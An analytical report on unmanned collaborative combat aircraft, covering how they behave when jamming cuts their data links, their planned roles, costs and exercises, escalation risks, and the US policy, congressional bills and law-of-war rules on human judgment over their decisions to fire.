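When jamming cuts the data link, the software has to identify each target on its own. It may also have less evidence to work with, because the same jamming can block IFF replies and position reports from friendly aircraft. Suppose 20 hostile and 5 friendly aircraft enter the area. If the software flags 99% of the hostile aircraft and 1% of the friendly ones as targets, about 0.25% of the aircraft it flags are friendly. If jamming worsens those rates to 90% and 10%, the share rises to 2.7%.

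A commander can reduce the danger by choosing an area with no friendly aircraft or civil flights, for instance deep inside enemy territory. The area should include a margin for navigation error and restrict where the missile hits as well as where the fighter is. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete engagements within the intended time and area, or else end them or get input from the operator. A fighter without a link can't get that input, so it has to end the attack if it can no longer determine whether the target is inside the area.

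The directive also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. Returning to base is therefore not automatically the right response under US policy, even though it is safest for bystanders.

### What is public about CCAs that lose their link

The US Air Force does not appear to have published what a CCA does when its link fails, including when it already has an approved target. A procedure may exist but be secret, because an enemy could exploit it. For example, an enemy who knew that every CCA returned to base after 30 seconds without contact would know how long to jam the link.

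The clearest public rule is in the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from a special senior review only if they have no autonomous mode. A fighter that started choosing its own targets when its link failed would therefore normally need that review.

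Recent tests show that an unmanned jet can fly a mission without continuous orders. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the US Navy loaded a mission plan onto an MQ-20 in September 2026, and the aircraft then carried it out. Ceder also writes that Shield AI's Hivemind software lets drones fly without GPS and with compromised communications. But he doesn't report that the Navy jammed the MQ-20, and an aircraft's ability to fly without a link doesn't determine whether it is allowed to fire.

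The Navy's December 2025 test with simulated intruders is perhaps closer to the case above, because the lead aircraft assigned the two drones areas to defend rather than specific targets. But nobody reported cutting the link.

### Does jamming make machine decisions to fire unavoidable?

Some argue that communications links will fail in any serious war, and that an aircraft that can't fight without one is useless when it matters most. Losey's *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (2023) quotes Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that in places "our communications are going to break and fail". Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025) warns that links that work perfectly in training may fail completely under jamming. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* names China's ability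 to disrupt the data behind air operations as a threat to American air superiority. CSIS concludes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because an enemy with fewer scruples will learn faster.

The first part of this argument is well supported, but it doesn't follow that software has to choose the targets. A fighter that has lost its link can still attack a jet that a person selected beforehand. Full autonomy is necessary only if the fighter has to attack aircraft that appear during a long loss of contact. This may be common on missions deep in enemy airspace and rare when a crewed jet is close by.

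The other side holds that short-range links, nearby crewed aircraft and limits set in advance can keep a person involved in the decision. In the case above, a crewed jet 20 km behind the unmanned fighter would be 80 km from the target, outside the 69 km launch range. Its signal to the fighter would be 100 times as strong as one from 200 km away. But the jet would still be exposed to other fighters and long-range ground-based missiles, and keeping people away from such threats is one reason to build unmanned fighters.

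Mobility Engineering describes a column of aircraft many miles long, with unmanned aircraft in front and crewed ones behind. If jamming cuts the lead aircraft's satellite link, they pass messages from aircraft to aircraft until they reach one outside the jammed area. Each relay adds delay, and if the column has only one chain of relays, the enemy can break it by shooting down a single aircraft.

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 controlled a YFQ-44A in flight, the first time an F-22 had controlled a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot acted as a "quarterback", giving high-level directives (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Such directives need much less data than steering by video, so they should be easier to protect from jamming.

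An F-35 pilot also sent orders to an MQ-20 from a tablet in a test announced in May, although Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the F-35 stayed on the ground. The orders travelled through satellites in low orbit, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2026). A satellite link gives an operator a second route if the direct radio link fails. None of these accounts describes jamming, so neither test is evidence that the links would survive it.

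The two sides are closer than they seem, because "limits set in advance" can mean very different things. An approval for one named jet that expires after a minute keeps a person's judgement in the attack. Permission to shoot at anything hostile in a 40 km square is what the first side calls a machine decision to fire, limited to an area. Schwencke (2026) argues in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* that the preference for a human "on the loop" rests on more than moral grounds. But a person on the loop can stop an attack only while the link works, so jamming removes this safeguard first.

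American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Either side could therefore get its way without a change in policy.

An unmanned fighter that loses its links will have to either wait or select its own targets, and how often it faces that choice depends on how long the links stay down. If a short message has a 20% chance of getting through each second, independently of earlier attempts, at least one gets through within 20 seconds about 99% of the time. But retrying doesn't help if a powerful jammer blocks every attempt for ten minutes. The Air Force could measure the length of these outages by flying an F-22 and a YFQ-44A against realistic jammers and recording how long they stay out of contact.

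## How do air forces plan to use these aircraft?

Most air forces want unmanned fighters to fly with crewed ones, usually in front, so that the aircraft closest to the enemy has no crew. The US has the most detailed public plans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), they cover air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance. In air combat, an unmanned fighter could serve as a forward sensor, an extra missile carrier, a decoy or a jammer. These roles differ greatly in how much target acquisition they require.

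### What each role requires

A forward sensor flies ahead, finds enemy aircraft and sends their tracks back. This is the hardest role, because the aircraft has to detect, track and perhaps identify targets itself. Its radar can be fairly modest, though. If the unmanned fighter flies 60 km ahead of a crewed one and its radar has a range of 60 km, the pilot can learn of targets up to 120 km away. But the unmanned fighter can give away its position when it transmits what it finds.

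An aircraft used to carry extra missiles does not need its own sensors if another aircraft sends it a target track accurate enough to fire on, as the F/A-18F did for the MQ-28 at Woomera.

Carrying weapons seems to be the main job of the first American CCAs. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary until January 2025, described the first batch as weapons carriers that were "all the same" and said the second could add sensors and possibly jammers, according to C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) lists combining sensor data among the onboard software's jobs, but that data could come from other aircraft.

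A CCA can serve as a decoy without acquiring any targets, as long as it shows up on the enemy's radar and looks enough like a crewed fighter to draw a missile. If two CCAs accompany each crewed fighter and the enemy can't tell them apart, only about one enemy missile in three will go towards a crewed fighter. CCAs are expensive decoys at roughly $30 million each, so this is probably a side benefit and not a reason to buy them.

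A jammer has to find radars, which is much easier than tracking a jet accurately enough to fire at it. An unmanned jammer 30 km from a radar needs a twenty-fifth of the power that a crewed one needs at 150 km. Jamming reveals the aircraft's position, which is a good reason to use an unmanned one.

These requirements may grow. Air Force officials expect the aircraft to start under pilots' supervision and gradually take on more independent roles, according to NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots*. A missile carrier that operates far from any crewed aircraft would have to find its own targets.

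### The F-22 flight of October 2026

In all four roles, a pilot must be able to direct the unmanned aircraft without flying it. In the F-22 flight of early October 2026, the YFQ-44A's software worked out how to follow the pilot's instructions, flew the manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov.

*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) points out that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks these were. The published accounts also don't mention a target or a sensor. The flight is therefore good evidence that a YFQ-44A can follow a fighter pilot's orders, but not that it can find an enemy.

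F-22 pilots had directed General Atomics' MQ-20 twice before the October 2026 flight. In October 2025, a pilot used a tablet in the cockpit. In February 2026, the F-22 itself ran the government's autonomy software, and the pilot used a purpose-built interface to send the MQ-20 on patrols and simulated attacks, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. General Atomics' president said the MQ-20 had also used its onboard sensors to make independent decisions. If the manufacturer's account is accurate, the February test was closer to target acquisition than the October 2026 flight, which was new mainly because it used an aircraft that the Air Force has ordered into production.

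### Exercise Emerald Flag

One fighter directing one CCA is much simpler than a battle. On 3 December 2026 the Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for Emerald Flag, an exercise run by the test wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that flight trackers showed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s landing at nearby Tyndall. No results were public by early December.

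Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, said in September that the CCAs would go through a full engagement "live" for the first time, as part of an attack on enemy air power alongside older and newer crewed fighters. "Live" probably means with real aircraft in flight, but not necessarily with live missiles. Bartlett expected the CCAs to play a small part, and he wanted to learn basic things, such as whether the radio and the button he presses to mark a target work.

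La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan. The CCAs would find threats with their own sensors and share the tracks with F-16s, F-22s and F-35s. A pilot or operator would then assign each target to the best-placed aircraft. That would test the CCAs as forward sensors. But the newspaper attributes little of this to anyone, and the plan is hard to reconcile with Kendall's description of the first batch.

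The most useful results would be how many targets the CCAs found before the crewed fighters did, and how often the formation counted one target as two. Emerald Flag usually focuses on networks and command systems, so the organisers may well record the double counts.

A similar aircraft, Boeing's MQ-28, has already flown in a large exercise, Valiant Shield, in the Pacific earlier in 2026, though it isn't formally part of the American CCA programme. *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that it flew with an F-15EX and tried out a forward arming and refuelling point.

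### How many the United States wants

The US Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) by 2032 and 1,000 in all. The 1,000 figure dates from 2023, when planners assumed two CCAs for each of about 500 advanced fighters, and the 2032 target is more recent. In April 2026, the Air Force planned to buy just over 150 CCAs before fiscal 2031, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*.

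The Air Force's request for fiscal 2027 has three parts:

- $996.5 million to buy the first production aircraft
- $150 million in advance procurement, which pays early for items needed for the 2028 aircraft
- about $1.37 billion for research and development

Military Times gives the total as about $2.37 billion, which covers procurement and research but not the $150 million for advance procurement. Including that brings the total to about $2.52 billion. Army Recognition gives only $1.431 billion for 2027, perhaps because it counted different budget lines. Congress may change the amounts. The House passed a defence bill that would cut the research money by nearly $137 million, or about a tenth, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

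The budget documents did not specify how many aircraft the money would buy (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*). An analyst quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants to procure first CCA drones in 2027* (2026) estimated about 30, which works out at $33 million each. The official in charge of the programme said in March that the cost was below the target of $30 million. Both figures could be right, because the first aircraft produced usually cost more than later ones, and procurement money often also covers spares and ground equipment.

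If the Air Force orders 30 aircraft in 2027, it will have to order another 470 over the following four or five years to reach 500, or roughly 95 to 120 a year. Those orders would cost $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion a year, about three times the first procurement request, excluding missiles, bases and crews.

CCAs are still cheap compared with crewed fighters. The 2027 budget request includes $5.4 billion for 38 F-35s, or about $142 million each, which is as much as four or five CCAs. But CCAs are also supposed to be cheap enough that commanders can afford to lose them. At $30 million per aircraft, losing one every hundred flights costs an average of $300,000 per flight. If the enemy shoots one down every ten flights, the average rises to $3 million.

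### The fighter shortfall

Part of the case for CCAs is that the Air Force is short of fighters. In May 2026 it had 1,098, which was 47 fewer than the minimum of 1,145 that the law required until 1 October 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). The Air Force told Congress that it needed 1,558 fighters by 2035.

The Air Force has 1,271 fighters in fiscal 2026, including backups and reserves kept to replace losses, according to The Aviationist's *USAF Fighter Fleet Is Below Congressional Minimum* (2026). That is 287 short of its goal of 1,558, which also includes those aircraft. The figure of 1,098 seems to count only aircraft assigned to a combat unit's main mission, as the legal minimum does, so subtracting it from 1,558 would probably overstate the shortfall, at 460. In October 2026 the Air Force sent Congress a lower goal of 1,509,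 according to Gray's *USAF Needs '1,509 Combat-Ready Jets' by 2035* (2026). This would reduce the gap to 238 if the method of counting hasn't changed.

CCAs cannot formally close any of these gaps, because the law counts an aircraft as a fighter only if it has one or two crew members, and the Air Force left unmanned aircraft out of its own goal. The Air Force describes CCAs as an addition to crewed fighters, not a replacement. They could still ease the shortage in practice if four crewed jets with eight CCAs can do work that would otherwise take six or eight crewed jets.

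### What simulations have shown

Kendall said in July 2026 that in Air Force simulations, the side with CCAs heavily defeats the side without them and loses no crewed fighters. In these simulations, pilots fight a battle together from simulated cockpits, with simulated friends and enemies appearing on their sensors.

He did not give the number of aircraft on each side, the quality of the enemy's missiles or the reliability of the data links. Without these, it is difficult to tell how much of the advantage came from the CCAs' abilities and how much from having more aircraft. A simple model of attrition, published by the engineer Frederick Lanchester in 1916, shows how much numbers alone can do. If A aircraft fight B equally good ones, and every aircraft can attack any opponent, the larger side has

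√(A² − B²)

aircraft left when it has destroyed the smaller one. Four against four is an even fight. Eight against four leaves the larger side with about 6.9, so it loses roughly one aircraft while destroying four.

A fairer simulation would give both sides equal budgets. Eight CCAs cost about as much as 1.7 F-35s, so four crewed fighters with eight CCAs should face about six crewed fighters. It should also include real sensor errors, or it can't show whether CCAs would hit friendly aircraft or waste missiles on decoys.

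The Mitchell Institute, a think tank tied to the Air & Space Forces Association, describes a war game in *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (2024). Teams of military and industry experts planned how to use hypothetical CCAs against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They sent the CCAs in ahead of crewed aircraft to distract, jam and attack Chinese forces, and preferred large numbers of cheaper designs to a few sophisticated ones. Military Times reports that Air Force officials drew a similar lesson about numbers from their own war games.

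The Mitchell Institute favours a larger Air Force, and it assumed the abilities of the notional aircraft in its game. The game is useful for comparing tactics and types of aircraft, but it isn't evidence that a real CCA can do what the players asked of it.

### Range, bases, missiles and workload

A war over Taiwan would involve long distances, and neither the YFQ-42 nor the YFQ-44 can currently refuel in the air. The flight from Creech to Tyndall, in Florida, covered about 2,870 km. The aircraft may have landed with plenty of fuel left, but if that distance was close to their limit, they could fight at most about 1,400 km from base and return, and less with missiles and hard manoeuvring. Guam is some 2,700 km from Taiwan, so on that assumption aircraft based there could reach Taiwan but not return. Okinawa is only about 600 km from Taiwan, but China can fire large numbers of missiles at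 its airfields.

The Air Force plans to respond to the threat of missile attacks on its bases by spreading aircraft across many small ones. In July 2026 it practised this with YFQ-44As at Creech, an established base in Nevada. Airmen refuelled the aircraft, loaded inert AIM-120s and launched them again, while measuring how many people and how much equipment this took, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Unlike Creech, a small Pacific airfield would also need fuel and missiles delivered, possibly under attack.

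As of April 2026, the Air Force had not decided where most CCAs would be based, who would maintain them or how they would fit into fighter squadrons. The Congressional Research Service also raised the problem of storing and transporting hundreds of CCAs. Officials hope to save money by training mostly in simulators and flying the aircraft less, but mechanics and weapons loaders still need real aircraft to practise on.

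More aircraft also need more missiles. La Opinión reports that the production FQ-44A will carry up to four AIM-120s, compared with two on the prototype. Arming 500 CCAs once would take 1,000 missiles at two each, or 2,000 at four each. Crewed fighters draw on the same stocks. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that operations in 2026 had exposed the "insufficient depth" of American munitions stocks. Unmanned fighters without missiles could still serve as sensors or decoys, but much of the first batch's capability would be wasted.

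Pilots' attention is also limited. The Air Force's notional plan gives each crewed fighter two CCAs, and Military Times reports that tests and simulations suggest a pilot can manage three to five. The number depends on how much attention each one needs. If each takes ten seconds of every minute, two take 20 seconds and five take 50, leaving the pilot ten seconds to fly and fight. A General Atomics vice president has acknowledged it is really hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons.

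Better controls solve only part of the problem of supervising these aircraft. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has flown with collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) compares the job to handling a dog. The software sometimes makes an unexpected but correct move, such as a turn that distracts an opponent, but a similar surprise could cause a collision with a friendly aircraft. The pilot therefore has to judge each surprise rather than assume it is a malfunction. The article proposes a manual that would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software and account for how much attention the operator can spare.

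### Which countries have them

Türkiye has the clearest claim to having an unmanned fighter in service, but its first three Kızılelmas are too few for much more than training and developing tactics. Each can fly for a little over three hours, so keeping one in the air around the clock would take about eight flights a day among the three. Indonesia has also ordered the Kızılelma, which shows confidence in the design but is weak evidence of how well the aircraft fights.

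China's GJ-11 may have entered service before Baykar's aircraft. China first displayed the stealthy flying wing in a 2019 parade, and in November 2025 its air force released video of one flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. The GJ-11's design suits attacks on ground targets, and China hasn't publicly shown it firing at another aircraft. Baykar's claim to have the first operational unmanned fighter is therefore reasonable if a fighter must have a proven air-to-air weapon, but doubtful if any armed unmanned jet counts. China also showed several newer unmanned jets at a parade in September 2025, some large enough to be fighters, but the parade revealed very little about their sensors or software.

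Australia and the United States have ordered production aircraft but are still mainly testing. In December 2025 Australia announced about A$1.4 billion for the MQ-28, including six operational aircraft. The United States hopes to have its collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) ready for operations towards the end of the decade. The Netherlands agreed in April to pay for two American CCAs. They will remain US property and fly from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, in a unit that includes Dutch personnel.

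European programmes are at an earlier stage. France plans an unmanned combat aircraft to accompany its Rafale fighters in the 2030s. Airbus and the American company Kratos have flown a version of Kratos's Valkyrie drone in Europe, and Helsing announced its own jet, the CA-1 Europa, in 2025. None of these aircraft is in service as an unmanned fighter.

Russia's S-70, a large stealthy drone, first flew in 2019 and still appears to be a prototype. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently after operators lost control of it. The wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held territory, where Ukraine could examine it. An air force that sends its newest unmanned aircraft over enemy territory risks losing the aircraft and letting the enemy study its technology.

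### Do cheaper losses make clashes more likely?

Unmanned fighters could make clashes more likely because a government risks less by sending them. It might use them for patrols near a rival's border that it would consider too dangerous for a pilot. The rival might also be more willing to shoot if it doesn't expect to kill anyone. But a government that loses only a machine is under less pressure to retaliate.

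The best evidence concerns retaliation for a downed aircraft. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through versions of the same crisis in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The players responded with more restraint when the loss was a drone, and a survey experiment supported this result.

In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets but called the attack off, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He may have had other reasons, and nobody knows what he would have done if a pilot had died, but it is hard to imagine him giving that reason after an American death.

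Restraint after each incident doesn't guarantee less fighting overall, because there may be more incidents. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two shoot-downs in ten years and half lead to further fighting, an average of one escalation a decade. If unmanned patrols lead to ten shoot-downs in the same period and a tenth escalate, the average is the same. Lin-Greenberg's experiment helps estimate the chance that a shoot-down escalates, but is much less useful for estimating how many shoot-downs there would be.

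His results also apply less well to unmanned fighters than to surveillance drones, because an unmanned fighter can shoot back. If one shoots down a crewed jet during a confrontation, only the jet's side loses a pilot, and it may retaliate as it would if a pilot had fired the missile. Its government may also be unable to tell whether an enemy commander ordered the shot or the software made a mistake. Kendall expects the two sides' CCAs to fight each other before long. Those battles could end without any deaths, and governments might find them easier to start and stop.

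## Who must decide to fire, and under what rules?

In its press release on the YFQ-44A's missile shot of July 2026, the U.S. Air Force wrote that its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". This promise covers only the CCA programme. Pentagon policy permits more autonomy, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

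### What the Air Force's promise leaves open

In the same release, General Dale White said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements are true if a person orders each attack and the software then prepares and releases the missile. But a pilot could define the parameters in at least three ways:

- "Attack track 14 within the next minute, from no more than 50 km away."
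- "Attack those four jets in whatever order works best."
- "Attack any hostile fighter in this 40 km square over the next 20 minutes."

A human decision comes before the shot in each case. With either of the first two orders, the pilot has also selected the targets, so the aircraft is semi-autonomous under the US definition. With the third, the software selects them, and the Air Force could claim to keep its promise only if it counted the pilot's permission as the decision to release every missile that follows. That would be a very loose reading of the promise. The release also calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous", so the Air Force probably means to allow only orders like the first two, but it has not said so explicitly.

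According to the release, the operator also "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". No operator can do that while the data link is down. The Air Force might mean that a CCA never fires without contact, in which case an enemy could stop it from firing by jamming the link. Or it might count an order given before the link failed as continuing control, so the aircraft could still attack a target the operator had approved.

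It is also unclear whether the limit is built into the software. If the code cannot launch a missile without an operator's order, lifting the limit takes new code and new tests. If only a policy forbids this, a commander could lift the limit much faster, perhaps during a war.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has deliberately not given "appropriate" a fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term" and explains that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

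The rule requires people to be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but no one has to steer it or approve each shot. A commander might well comply by checking that no airliners are due in a block of airspace, then sending in an unmanned fighter to attack any hostile jet there.

A stricter rule would be hard to write for every weapon, because a ship's gun may have a few seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a fighter may follow its target for several minutes. But a standard loose enough to fit both is hard to break, and therefore hard to enforce. The directive's more specific duties probably do more to restrain an unmanned fighter.

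Testing is the most demanding of these duties. The armed forces have to show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. For an unmanned fighter, this should mean testing against jamming, decoys and targets that try to escape, all of which are missing from the published trials. The forces also have to retest the system if machine learning or anything else changes how it operates, so retraining an agent after every few flights would require a lot of retesting.

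The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training that covers the system's limits in realistic conditions.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance on AI. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. But the sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a 2021 memo that is less binding than the directive. KJZZ does not say whether any of the projects was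 a CCA.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Some weapons also need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development begins, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

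The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases with people in them, or the crewed vehicles that carry them, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed unmanned vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

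The second and third exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel" targets, which means equipment as opposed to people.

Outsiders can't tell whether a particular aircraft has gone through the review. Human Rights Watch reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have been through it. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon still refused to discuss individual weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

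The Pentagon must report to Congress each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. It must also notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice may include a classified annex.

### The directive applied to an unmanned fighter

An unmanned fighter that attacks only jets a pilot has assigned to it needs ordinary testing and a legal review, but it is exempt from senior review if it has no autonomous mode. That condition is hard to apply because software that can choose the best shot among four assigned jets could probably do the same with any four jets on its display. The exemption depends on the modes the designers intended, so the aircraft could qualify if the Air Force did not build a mode that attacks unassigned targets. If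 a later update added such a mode, the aircraft would need senior review even if pilots never used the mode.

The fighter could instead patrol, report its target to an operator and fire unless the operator objects. It needs the senior review if it is hunting enemy aircraft, but probably not if it is protecting another unmanned aircraft from an incoming missile. It probably would need the review to protect a crewed F-22 flying beside it in the same way, because the exemption for crewed vehicles covers only weapons on board the vehicle itself.

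It is less clear whether a supervised fighter could use the exemption to shoot down the jet that launched the missile. A jet is equipment, but it usually has a person inside. The word "materiel" may mean only that the weapon must aim at objects instead of individual people, in which case a crewed jet would count as materiel.

A fighter with its radio off and orders to attack any hostile aircraft in an area is a fully autonomous weapon. The directive allows such a weapon if the senior officials approve it. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of the review but did not forbid these weapons. According to Just Security, the directive means that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use. That may describe current practice, but the Air Force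 could field one without a change to the directive.

The directive applies to weapons, not to the software that recommends targets to people. If a network of computers suggests a jet as a target and a pilot accepts, the pilot counts as having selected it. The attacking aircraft is then semi-autonomous, no matter how little the pilot knew about the target.

### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document in a June report that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

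The document also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and that commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That is consistent with the new chapter, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. The chapter does not authorise any particular aircraft to fire, but it makes the Air Force's promise look more like current policy than a permanent principle.

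On 5 June President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI reliable and controllable.

The memorandum does not mention human judgment, so it does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the directive's central rule. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An unmanned fighter that fired unless somebody objected would meet that definition as long as its communications link worked.

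The White House also wants to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The policy followed a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive said the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Anthropic makes general-purpose AI models, not flight software, but a supplier of CCA software could conflict with the same policy if it insisted on a lock that prevented launches without a person's approval, unless the government also wanted the lock.

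Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned the 90-day deadline in a letter that month. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger an incident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". He considered this risk higher because the United States could lose basing or overflight rights after an incident.

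The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no new directive had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so part of the policy may stay secret. By law, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made.

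### Bills in Congress

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explains it in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

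The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons.

Records of target selection would be especially useful for unmanned fighters. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, investigators could compare what the crew believed with what the ship's computers recorded. An unmanned fighter has no crew to interview, so without good records nobody could establish whether it swapped two tracks, misread a reply or followed a bad order.

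Senator Mark Kelly (2026) proposed a stricter test before fielding in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The head of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, would have to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision. For certification, an independent team would have to attack the system, including by jamming, spoofing and cutting its communications. Testers would repeat the work after each significant software update and publish their standards. The armed forces would also have to report cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent, even if it never fired.

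These would be valuable tests for an unmanned fighter. However, Kelly's design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only "when appropriate given system design". One of them calls for manual control when an enemy jams the system. An unmanned fighter that has lost its link can't be controlled manually, so the Air Force could argue that the rule doesn't fit its design. A rule against selecting new targets while out of contact would be easier to check.

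DOT&E might also struggle to do the work. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

Neither proposal appears to be law yet. The Senate committee's text includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill, but the two chambers still have to agree on a final defence bill. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the final bill was still unsettled in early December, including whether Congress would support a new command for autonomous warfare, which the Pentagon wants to set up by October 2027. Only the Senate bill included the committee's version of that command, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

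Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, but these ideas would have a good chance of returning. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He co-wrote the bill the committee based its text on.

### The law of war in air combat

The law of war applies whatever the Pentagon or Congress decides. It places duties on people and states, so a commander can't pass them on to software. The fullest statement of the rules on attacks is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Australia, Britain and China are parties to it. The United States and Türkiye are not, but the basic rules still bind those two countries as customary law.

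**Distinction** means attacking only military targets. An enemy fighter is a military target by its nature, even when it is not attacking, so this rule is often easier to apply in the air than in a city. A civil airliner is protected unless its use, such as carrying troops, makes it a military target. An aircraft that takes no part in the war, or a protected medical flight, may look much like a target on radar.

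A fighter that shoots down an allied jet by mistake has usually not broken the rule of distinction, because the jet is a military aircraft. Crews rely instead on rules of engagement to protect them from friendly fire. These are orders that set out when a force may shoot, and they can be much stricter than the law. In Vietnam, American crews often had to identify a jet by sight before firing, which cancelled much of the advantage of their long-range missiles. An air force could give its unmanned fighters a similar rule, or require two independent kinds of identification.

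The law also protects people who can no longer fight. Nobody may attack an aviator parachuting from an aircraft in distress. If the first missile has left a jet burning and out of control, the software should detect that before it fires a second one.

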